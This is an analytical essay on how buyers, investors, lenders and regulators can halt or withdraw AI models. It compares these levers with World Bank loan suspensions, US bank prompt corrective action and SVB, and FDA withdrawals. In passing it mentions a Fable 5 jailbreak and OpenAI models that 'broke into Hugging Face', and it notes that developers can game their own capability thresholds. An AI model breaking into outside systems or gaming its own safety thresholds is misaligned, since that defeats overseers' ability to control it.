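Anthropic refused to meet the Pentagon's demands by the deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as its government sales.

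Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the designation relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public stance, and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. For the time being, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. The litigation was still going on in June, when the Commerce Department's export-control directive took Fable 5 offline.

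### The power of a buyer

A customer can stop using a product without a regulator's permission and can usually close its own accounts, so it can act much faster than the European Commission or a court. But it can also choose not to act. Officials kept Grok despite strong evidence of harmful output and dropped Claude without any finding that it had failed a safeguard. The Claude decision was not necessarily unreasonable, since the Pentagon was entitled to want a supplier whose terms suited it. Still, both decisions seem to have depended on whether senior officials wanted the product on the terms available.

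Courts are better at checking agencies that stop using AI too readily than agencies that fail to stop. Anthropic could sue because it had lost business and faced a damaging label. Someone harmed by a federal AI system that had no impact assessment cannot enforce M-25-21, and would have to find a law that the agency had broken, such as a privacy or discrimination statute.

The six-month phase-out also suggests that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on Claude. Six months is a reasonable time to replace a supplier after a dispute over terms, but far too long if the model is endangering people. An agency that wants to be able to leave quickly needs a tested substitute and the right contract. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argued in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that agencies should name someone who can halt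 a system without a long internal review. He also wanted contracts to guarantee access to logs, notice of changes to the model, and the right to intervene.

Agencies can get such terms most easily before signing a contract. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued an AI purchasing policy in October 2026 that agencies could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. The policy came a year after the Grok agreement.

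## Financing commitments: what can stop the money

A government agency can cancel its subscription to a model, but investors and lenders commit far larger sums to the companies that make them. They often pay in instalments, and after evidence of harm they might withhold the next one if their contracts allow it. None of the published conditions on the largest investments in OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 concerned harm or safety. The World Bank does attach such conditions to its loans, and in April 2024 it used them to stop paying for a tourism project in Tanzania.

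### Instalments, loans and leases

Investors may buy shares in an AI company in stages, known as tranches. Lenders may also release a loan in stages, for example as builders finish each part of a data centre. AI companies also make long commitments to pay for computing. They lease chips or buildings for a fixed period, or sign cloud contracts that require a minimum payment whether or not they use the capacity.

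Suppose the vendor of the benefits system borrows 40 million in four instalments to build a data centre. The table lists four kinds of clause that could interrupt the loan.

| Clause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition precedent | Something that must be true before the lender has to pay | The building has electricity before the third instalment |
| Covenant | A promise the borrower must keep while the loan lasts | The vendor keeps at least 5 million in cash |
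| Event of default | An event that lets the lender demand early repayment | The vendor misses an interest payment |
| Material adverse change clause | A right to refuse payment, or declare a default, if the business seriously worsens | The vendor loses its largest customer |

A lender could use the loan's terms to respond when a system wrongly refuses people. For instance, it could require an independent test of the system's error rate before each instalment, which would create a formal trigger for withholding money without a regulator. Without such a term, the lender would have to argue that the refusals had damaged the vendor's business enough to count as a material adverse change. Courts tend to read material adverse change clauses narrowly, and a lender that wrongly withholds money may owe damages. Because such a clause protects the lender's money, the lender probably couldn't invoke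 it if the system wrongly refused thousands of people but the city kept paying for it.

### OpenAI's conditional funding

OpenAI's three largest recent investors all agreed to pay in stages.

| Investor and year | Money still to come | Published or reported condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and co-investors, 2025 | Up to $30 billion after an initial $10 billion | OpenAI changes how it divides its profits | SoftBank completed its payments in December 2025 |
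| Nvidia, 2025 | Up to $100 billion, under a letter of intent | OpenAI brings each gigawatt of computing capacity into use | Nvidia committed $30 billion in February 2026 |
| SoftBank, 2026 | $30 billion in three instalments | "Customary closing conditions" | Fully paid by early October 2026 |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $30 billion in three instalments | None published | Fully paid by early October 2026 |
| Amazon, 2026 | $35 billion after an initial $15 billion | Secret, but reportedly a share sale or a technical milestone | Fully paid by the end of July 2026 |

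SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set the clearest condition in its 2025 deal with OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) tied the full second payment to a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or early 2026 in some circumstances. A waterfall is the order in which a company's owners share its profits, and OpenAI's old one capped what investors could earn. OpenAI restructured that October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Investors can evidently get an AI company to make a large change by tying a large payment to a precise condition with a deadline.

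In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan that would have linked Nvidia's money to new data centres. A larger funding round followed in February 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put it at $110 billion, of which Amazon was to supply $50 billion.

Amazon said only that it would pay the last $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the conditions under negotiation would require OpenAI to pursue a public sale of shares or reach a milestone in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. The AGI condition would release money because a model had become more capable, at a time when the risk of serious harm may also be rising.

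Neither event had happened by the end of July, yet Amazon paid in full. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, attributes the decision to a new contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. The new contract removed a restriction that had stopped Amazon's cloud business from serving OpenAI. Payment conditions of this kind protect the investor, so the investor can usually waive them. An investor could usually waive a safety condition too, unless somebody else had the right to insist on it.

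One of these contracts may still contain a safety condition. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that Amazon's public filing blacks out the milestone, the events that would end its obligation to pay, and the definition of a material breach. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) refers to "customary closing conditions", which usually require the company receiving the investment to have described itself accurately. If OpenAI had hidden a serious incident from SoftBank, that might have delayed a payment. But outsiders cannot invoke a secret term or tell whether an investor has waived it.

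The incidents at OpenAI did not stop its investors from paying, which is some evidence of how these contracts work in practice. OpenAI received the last of Amazon's money at the end of July, the month in which its models broke into Hugging Face. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reports that Amazon paid $21.3 billion after the end of June. By 2 October, a week after OpenAI paused training for the second time, SoftBank and Nvidia had each paid their final $10 billion, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). The investors may have thought OpenAI was handling the incidents well, or they may have had no right to refuse.

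SoftBank also had a financial reason to keep paying. It paid its July instalment with borrowed money, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The full $30 billion would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion. Refusing an instalment over safety could have frightened other investors and reduced the value of the shares SoftBank already owned. All three companies have now paid, so they can no longer withhold money from this round, though they could refuse to join the next one.

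### Bills that continue when a model stops

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, published in October 2026, details what the company owes. 凤凰网's *在座各位AI，都是“垃圾”* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $269.4 billion of computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under contracts that end between 2033 and 2036. Most require minimum payments even if Anthropic uses less. A lease of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom adds about $161.2 billion before interest, and Anthropic generally cannot cancel it.

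Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. It told investors that it had to grow quickly to "generate the cash flows necessary to satisfy these commitments".

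Fixed bills like these raise the cost of withdrawing a model (C), because the company loses the revenue but saves little.

*Illustration 5 (invented numbers).* A model earns 500 million a month and uses computing that costs 300 million. Withdrawing it for a month would prevent 1,000 million in harm if the evidence is right.

If the company can cancel the computing: C = 500 − 300 = 200 million, so p must exceed 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2

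If it has to pay anyway: C = 500 million, so p must exceed 500 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5

If there is a 30% chance that the evidence is right, the first company would withdraw the model and the second would keep selling it, even though the danger to the public is the same. This assumes that both companies count all of the harm.

Anthropic could still give the computing capacity from a withdrawn model to its researchers. By Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. Using the capacity for research would have some value, but it would not cover the company's bills.

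Anthropic also has $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in commitments through 2045, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic's cash would cover the commitments for about 22 months (131 ÷ 70.7 × 12) if it had no other costs. Debt should not stop Anthropic from withdrawing a model for a few weeks. The pressure would be much greater on a company with similar contracts and less cash, or on Anthropic if the withdrawal lasted years.

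### A government suspension from the lender's side

When a government suspends a model, revenue from it can stop the same day, while interest, rent and minimum payments continue. A lender that has not yet paid out the full loan may invoke a material adverse change clause and withhold the rest. If the company then misses a payment, its lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole debt. Loan contracts often treat a default on one debt as a default on others, so lenders who would otherwise have waited may also demand repayment. A suspension intended to last a month could bankrupt a company short of cash.

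A suspension could also cause losses at companies that don't make models. 鲍, in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, cites an estimate by the rating agency S&P that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion in future business that customers have contracted with Oracle, which supplies computing. S&P already gives Oracle its lowest investment-grade rating. If a long suspension left OpenAI unable to pay, Oracle might struggle to repay what it borrowed to build the data centres. Oracle's lenders would then have a reason to oppose the suspension, and a regulator would have to consider whether the suspension could cause a wider financial crisis.

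Losses from a suspension would fall unevenly on lenders. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) describes a proposed chip loan with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Because senior lenders are repaid first, junior lenders would have more reason to ask before lending how likely a suspension was, and to charge for the risk.

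The 18-day Fable 5 shutdown was a mild test, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. But the shutdown alerted investors to a new risk. Within four days of the order, Roytburg (2026) wrote about the government's ability to shut the company down in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) called the intervention unprecedented. Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, saw an "obvious disruptive risk to the entire AI growth story", according to the Miami Herald (2026).

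Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic described the June shutdown in its prospectus and warned that similar government action could happen again. The company also said that the president's February order to stop using its models, and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, might cause material losses of revenue. This gives investors a reason to care about Anthropic's relations with the government, but less reason to care about harm that no government has noticed.

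Rating agencies have said more about debt. KBRA, a smaller American agency, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. S&P lowered Oracle's rating in the summer because of its borrowing and leases, and in October it warned that Meta's spending on AI could leave Meta short of cash for years. Mark Habib of S&P said that financing for data centres and smaller AI firms may create obligations the agency does not capture, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). An agency that may be missing some debts is unlikely to have a good estimate of the chance that a regulator will withdraw permission for a particular model, or of what that would cost.

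### Are financiers faster than regulators?

There is a reasonable case for relying on financiers, because they can act faster than regulators. An investor with the right clause can refuse an instalment on the day it falls due, without a hearing, a public consultation or proof that anyone broke the law. It can also demand information that a regulator might spend months trying to get. The European Commission was preparing its first proceedings four months after it gained its first powers over general-purpose models, while investors were reassessing AI companies within days of the order against Fable 5.

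Investors can react just as quickly to ordinary business news. 凤凰网 reported in November that when Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 45%, some shareholders and potential buyers began discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. No regulator could threaten the company with a $500 billion loss that quickly.

But in both cases investors were responding to the prospect of lower profits. Harm to the public affects them only when a customer leaves, a court awards damages or a government intervenes, so they will often act after the regulator. General Motors stopped funding Cruise more than a year after California suspended Cruise's permit. When a harmful product is profitable, investors may press the company to sell more of it. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, did act quickly over the Fable 5 jailbreak by calling government officials, but there is no public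 sign that it threatened to withhold money.

A company's computing suppliers can sometimes stop a deployment more directly. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), though 凤凰网 reports that this applies only after an initial fixed period. PitchBook estimated that moving to other suppliers in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceXAI could give notice without evidence of harm, but because its Grok models compete with Claude, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was acting for safety or trying to damage a rival. The 90-day notice period is also too long to stop a dangerous model quickly.

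Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection against pressure from investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. The directors could therefore defend a costly withdrawal as part of their duty. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone Claude had harmed would need some other legal claim.

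### A loan with a harm trigger: REGROW in Tanzania

The World Bank lends to governments on condition that they follow its rules on the treatment of people and the environment. One such loan, of $150 million, paid for the Resilient Natural Resource Management for Tourism and Growth project (REGROW), which was meant to develop tourism in southern Tanzania, partly by improving Ruaha National Park. People living near the park accused its rangers of killings, sexual assault and cattle seizures, according to Mongabay's *Human rights allegations prompt World Bank to freeze projects funds in Tanzania* (2024).

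| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The government announces that it will evict five villages and 47 sub-villages inside the park |
| June 2023 | Two residents complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel |
| 18 April 2024 | The Bank suspends payments |
| 3 May 2024 | The same residents warn the Panel that evictions are imminent |
| September 2024 | The Panel completes its investigation |
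| 6 November 2024 | The project ends at the government's request |
| 1 April 2025 | The Bank's board approves a plan to address the Panel's findings |

The Inspection Panel is independent of the staff who manage the Bank's loans. According to the World Bank (2025), it accepts complaints from people who believe that a project has harmed them or is likely to. The two residents could therefore complain without having a contract with the Bank or waiting for an eviction. They argued, according to the Panel, that the Bank had not applied its own written policies on involuntary resettlement. The Panel kept their names secret because they feared retaliation. Zawya's *World Bank to spend $112mln to fix flaws in wound-up Tanzania project* reports that an American campaign group, the Oakland Institute, was understood to have supported them.

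The published terms of OpenAI's funding include nothing comparable. Someone harmed by ChatGPT can complain to OpenAI or go to court, but has no right to make SoftBank or Amazon investigate before the next payment. Investors could create that right by letting an independent panel hear complaints and agreeing to publish its findings. They would also have to write down what OpenAI must do, so that the panel has a standard to apply.

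Bank management, rather than the Panel, suspended payments, five months before the Panel finished its investigation. According to the World Bank (2025), it did so because Tanzania had begun preparing to resettle people without following the resettlement rules it had agreed for the project. The Bank also found fault with the arrangements for handling complaints and reporting incidents. Because Tanzania had broken written terms, the Bank could act without first deciding whether each alleged killing had taken place. The complaint to the Panel probably still helped, because it made the Bank look more closely and gave campaigners an official case to follow.

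Even with written rules, the Bank was slow to decide. The Inspection Panel's *Board Discusses Panel’s Investigation Report on Tanzania REGROW Project* (2025) dates the first complaint to 20 June 2023, 303 days before the suspension. (The Bank's own pages date it a month later.) California's DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. The Bank's case was harder, since it had contested reports from a large rural area, while the DMV had a video of one accident. But a harm trigger in a contract does not guarantee that a financier will use it quickly.

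The suspension also gave the Bank limited control over events in the park, because the Bank did not command the rangers. In their second complaint, two weeks after the suspension, the residents reported more seizures of cattle and farm equipment. The Bank's condition for resuming payments was also vague. It would wait until it was "confident that the project is upholding" its standards, according to Africanews' *World Bank suspends funding for Tanzania tourism project* (2024).

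Tanzania never had to meet that condition, because it asked for the project to end. Once the loan ended, the Bank could no longer offer further payments in return for better treatment of the residents. A company with other investors could likewise escape a safety condition by giving up the money and continuing the deployment. An AI developer that depended on one lender for its data centres would find this harder.

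The park's expansion threatened the livelihoods of more than 84,000 people, according to *Civil society and communities achieve victory as World Bank cancels tourism project* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank. The Panel criticised the Bank's handling of the project more than Tanzania's conduct, according to Zawya. In April 2025, five months after the loan had ended, the board approved a plan that committed the Bank to further spending in the area. The Bank also announced a redress fund, and therefore accepted some responsibility for what it had financed.

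## US banks: capital thresholds that oblige supervisors to act

The World Bank could choose when to stop paying Tanzania, and took 303 days to decide. In 1991 the US Congress tried to take that kind of choice away from bank supervisors by setting in advance how weak a bank could become before they had to intervene. Two waves of bank failures have since tested the law, so there is much more evidence about it than about any rule for AI.

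A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, which is roughly how much it can lose before it can no longer repay its depositors. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, which are mostly loans and bonds.

### Why Congress limited supervisors' discretion

In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, many American mortgage lenders ran out of capital, and supervisors let them stay open in the hope that they would recover. Waiting often made the losses larger. Federal insurance protected most depositors, so they had little reason to withdraw their money. Owners who had already lost their capital had a strong incentive to gamble, because they would keep their business if a risky loan paid off and the insurance fund would cover the loss if it failed.

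Supervisors were also too gentle with ordinary banks. GAO, the congressional audit office, concluded in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO wanted "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices.

Congress adopted only part of this idea. Section 38 of the amended Federal Deposit Insurance Act, known as prompt corrective action, ties compulsory steps to a bank's capital. Its purpose is to deal with troubled banks "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund", according to the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund with money from banks. Section 39 covers management, pay and the quality of a bank's loans, but lets regulators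 decide whether weaknesses in those areas call for action.

### Five categories and a deadline

Section 38 sorts banks into five categories. The table shows the thresholds in force during the 2008 crisis. Regulators have since raised some of them and added another measure.

| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1 capital, risk-based | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
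| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisors must impose tougher measures, such as a sale of shares or new directors |
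| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. The risk-based ratios count safe assets at less than their full value, while the leverage ratio counts every asset in full. A bank must pass all three tests to be well or adequately capitalised. It falls into the lowest category if its tangible equity, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, is 2% of total assets or less.

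*Illustration 6 (invented numbers).* A bank has 1,000 million in assets and owes 940 million, so its capital is 60 million. Each bad loan it writes off reduces its assets and capital by the same amount. Suppose all of its capital is tangible equity, and the leverage ratio is the first test it fails.

| Losses so far (millions) | Capital ÷ assets | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
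| 15 | 45 ÷ 985 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 25 | 35 ÷ 975 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 35 | 25 ÷ 965 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 43 | 17 ÷ 957 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

When supervisors close this bank, its accounts still show $957 million in assets against $940 million in debts. If the accounts are right, the bank's assets can repay everyone it owes, and the insurance fund loses nothing.

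This is one of the most complete correction paths in any industry. Supervisors must act when a bank's capital falls below a set level, and the bank meets a measurable condition for return by rebuilding its capital to the adequate level. Enforcement is strong because the agency that licensed the bank can close it and put the FDIC in charge. Supervisors can miss the 90-day deadline only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC agree and record why another course would better serve the law's purpose.

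### The 2008 crisis

Few banks failed in the decade after 1994, so the law had its first serious test when the financial crisis began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
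| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, with adequate capital and off the problem list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without entering these categories. In total, more than 300 banks failed from 2007 to 2010, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion.

All 270 banks that failed after triggering the law caused losses, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the invented bank above, a loss of that share would be about 265 million, more than six times the 43 million it had recorded. Selling assets in a crisis accounts for part of such a gap, but much of it must have come from bad loans that banks had not yet written off.

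The 25 banks that had not gone through prompt corrective action had a median loss of 29.1%, which is nearly the same. After GAO used a regression to control for differences in the banks' loans, bonds and deposits, losses to the fund were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This test could easily miss benefits of the law because it compares only banks that failed. It leaves out any bank that the law saved, and any that avoided trouble by holding more capital than the law required, a practice FDIC officials told GAO was common. Regulators also valued the 90-day deadline. State officials could cite it when pressed to keep a local bank open, and the advance notice gave buyers time to inspect the bank, which led to higher bids.

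A joint evaluation published by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) found that regulators had appropriately applied the steps the thresholds required, but that the reliance on capital and the sudden economic decline had limited the effect of those steps.

### Why capital falls too late

A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which happens late in its decline. First it makes too many risky loans, often to a single industry. Then borrowers miss payments, and the bank may wait to see whether they catch up before it records a loss. By the time several large loans have gone bad, the bank may be unable to find investors willing to replace its capital. GAO found that nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalisation. Of the 270 banks, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they entered the supervisory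 process.

Earlier signs were available in measures that researchers had identified in the 1990s, including overdue loans, earnings and unstable funding. GAO built a statistical model from these measures. For early 2008, the model gave the banks that later bypassed prompt corrective action an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO fitted the model to data from the crisis, so its forecasts would probably have been less accurate in real time.

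Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on supervisors' watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median bank had been on it for 631 days. But the list did not oblige anyone to act. In a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28% received none until their last 90. Supervisors acted sooner as the crisis went on, and for later failures these figures fell to 22% and 8%.

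An earlier trigger would also cause more false stops. Of banks with a 20% chance of failing within a year, four out of five will survive the year, and closing them all would be absurd. Under the rule that stopping is worthwhile when p × H exceeds C, a correction at that probability has to prevent harm worth more than five times its cost. A temporary ban on dividends or rapid growth might easily do so.

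### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and SVB put much of it into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and US rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022. By the end of the year, the bonds that SVB planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15.2 billion less than it had recorded, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That loss in value was nearly as large as SVB's total equity of $15.5 billion.

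The rules let banks leave such losses out of their capital, because a bank that holds a sound bond until it matures is repaid in full. SVB's parent company therefore reported a main capital ratio of 12.1%, above the 6.5% a bank needed to count as well capitalised. Subtracting the $15.2 billion of losses, before tax, would have left SVB with equity of less than 0.2% of its assets, below the 2% at which supervisors must generally close a bank.

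A milder change, restoring the pre-2019 rules, would not have obliged supervisors to act. Those rules would have required a bank like SVB to count losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, but not on those it meant to keep. The Federal Reserve calculated that this would have reduced SVB's capital ratio only to 10.4%. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that SVB would still have been well capitalised, and that information about its unrealised losses was already public.

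The losses became dangerous when SVB needed cash. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day, although SVB had never triggered prompt corrective action.

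SVB's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, acting through its regional bank in San Francisco. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (written notices of problems that a bank has to fix). This was about triple the number at similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on SVB's access to cash, and considered a lower rating for governance but put it off |
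| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered SVB's ratings for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| February 2023 | Named SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's governors on the effects of rising rates |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had the enforcement agreement in draft when SVB closed |

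The number of findings makes the supervisors' evidence look better than it was. About a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security, and only one concerned interest rates. In 2020 and 2021, examiners saw weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk but only gave advice. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers and needed to direct them at core financial risks. This argument is persuasive, because supervisors had good evidence that SVB was badly run but did not fully appreciate how quickly its depositors could leave.

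### Why the supervisors waited

The enforcement agreement took more than seven months to draft. Lawyers and officials at several agencies had to contribute, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. Even a finished agreement might have achieved little, because such agreements are private and supervisors cannot enforce them with penalties.

The decision in late 2021 not to lower SVB's rating was probably more important. SVB had just grown large enough to get a new supervisory team, which thought the bank's governance might be deficient. But the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. According to the Federal Reserve, staff broadly described reluctance to overturn a recent rating and a feeling that supervisors, not banks, now bore the burden of proof.

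Staff attributed this feeling to pressure from policymakers after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks, although no written policy required them to collect more evidence. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on SVB's technology because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it. Resources were also short, as the hours scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing rapidly.

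The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, and the official in charge had taken office after most of the policies the review criticised. The review also admitted that the effect of those policies was hard to judge. But GAO reached a similar conclusion about slow escalation, and the problem extended to the FDIC. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, and the FDIC, which supervised it, did not substantially lower its rating until the day before it failed, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

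Supervisors also failed to act on a rule that SVB had clearly broken. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to pass its own test of a sudden outflow of money, and it repeatedly failed that test. The Federal Reserve later concluded that supervisors should have responded to this breach of its regulations by demanding immediate action, but at the time they accepted SVB's description of the shortfall as "operational". A formal trigger can therefore fail if the people who apply it are free to reclassify a breach.

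### The search for an earlier trigger

Since 2011 GAO has recommended triggers based on factors other than capital, such as risky concentrations of loans or poor management. Regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, had already directed the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention in large banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed these rules in 2012 but never finalized them.

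The Federal Reserve instead gave examiners ten factors to weigh before escalating a problem. One was the number of open findings, but the guidance did not specify how many were too many. Officials told GAO that precise criteria could leave examiners too little room for judgement, which they need because banks differ and new risks appear. They have a point, since a rule written after 2008 would probably have focused on bad property loans, while SVB's losses came from bonds with little risk of default. But a minimum standard for escalation could still leave examiners free to act sooner.

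Under a compromise the FDIC adopted in August 2023, examiners must consider enforcement if a bank repeats a serious problem or leaves it uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and must justify in writing any recommendation against it. Staff who want to wait therefore have to make the case, whereas at SVB that burden fell on staff who wanted to act. GAO thought the change would have prompted examiners to consider escalating concerns about Signature as early as 2019, though it would not have required them to escalate.

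Changes since then have been modest. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documentation, much as the witness in Congress had recommended. This could draw attention to risks like those in SVB's bonds, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on what examiners find. GAO reports that the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its criteria for escalation in August 2026, and that Congress had not acted on the proposed new triggers as of February.

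The liquidity coverage ratio might have given an earlier warning. It compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money likely to leave in a 30-day crisis, and the largest banks must keep it at 100% or more. SVB would have had to meet this standard under the rules that applied before 2019. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB's ratio was 99.3% in March 2022, a year before it failed, and 73.2% that September, though SVB might have managed its money differently if the rule had applied. Meeting the standard would not have saved the bank in a run, since the shortfall in February 2023 was about $14 billion and customers tried to withdraw ten times that in two days. The breach would have been useful mainly as a reason for supervisors to intervene months earlier.

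Early indicators often rely on forecasts, which makes them easier to manipulate than recorded losses. SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it resolved the latest breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, without reducing the risk. AI developers have a similar opportunity when they judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

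The benefits office would face the same choice of indicator. If it had to suspend its AI system after losing a certain number of court cases, the count would be hard to dispute, but thousands of people might already have gone without money. It could get an earlier warning by having independent caseworkers recheck a random sample of refusals every week. It would then suspend the system if they overturned more than a set share. The office would have to fix that share and the sampling method before it saw the first results.

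## US drugs and medical devices: withdrawing approval after new evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs on early evidence but requires the company to run a further trial after the drug goes on sale. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval. The agency has approved drugs this way since 1992, in hundreds of cases. Most makers of withdrawn drugs gave up without forcing the FDA to issue a contested order. The maker of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, fought withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval for four years after its trial failed.

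### Approval on condition of a later trial

A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, or that it improves a measure already known to predict such a benefit. The trials needed to show this can take many years. During the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a quicker route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions. The company can rely on an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists.

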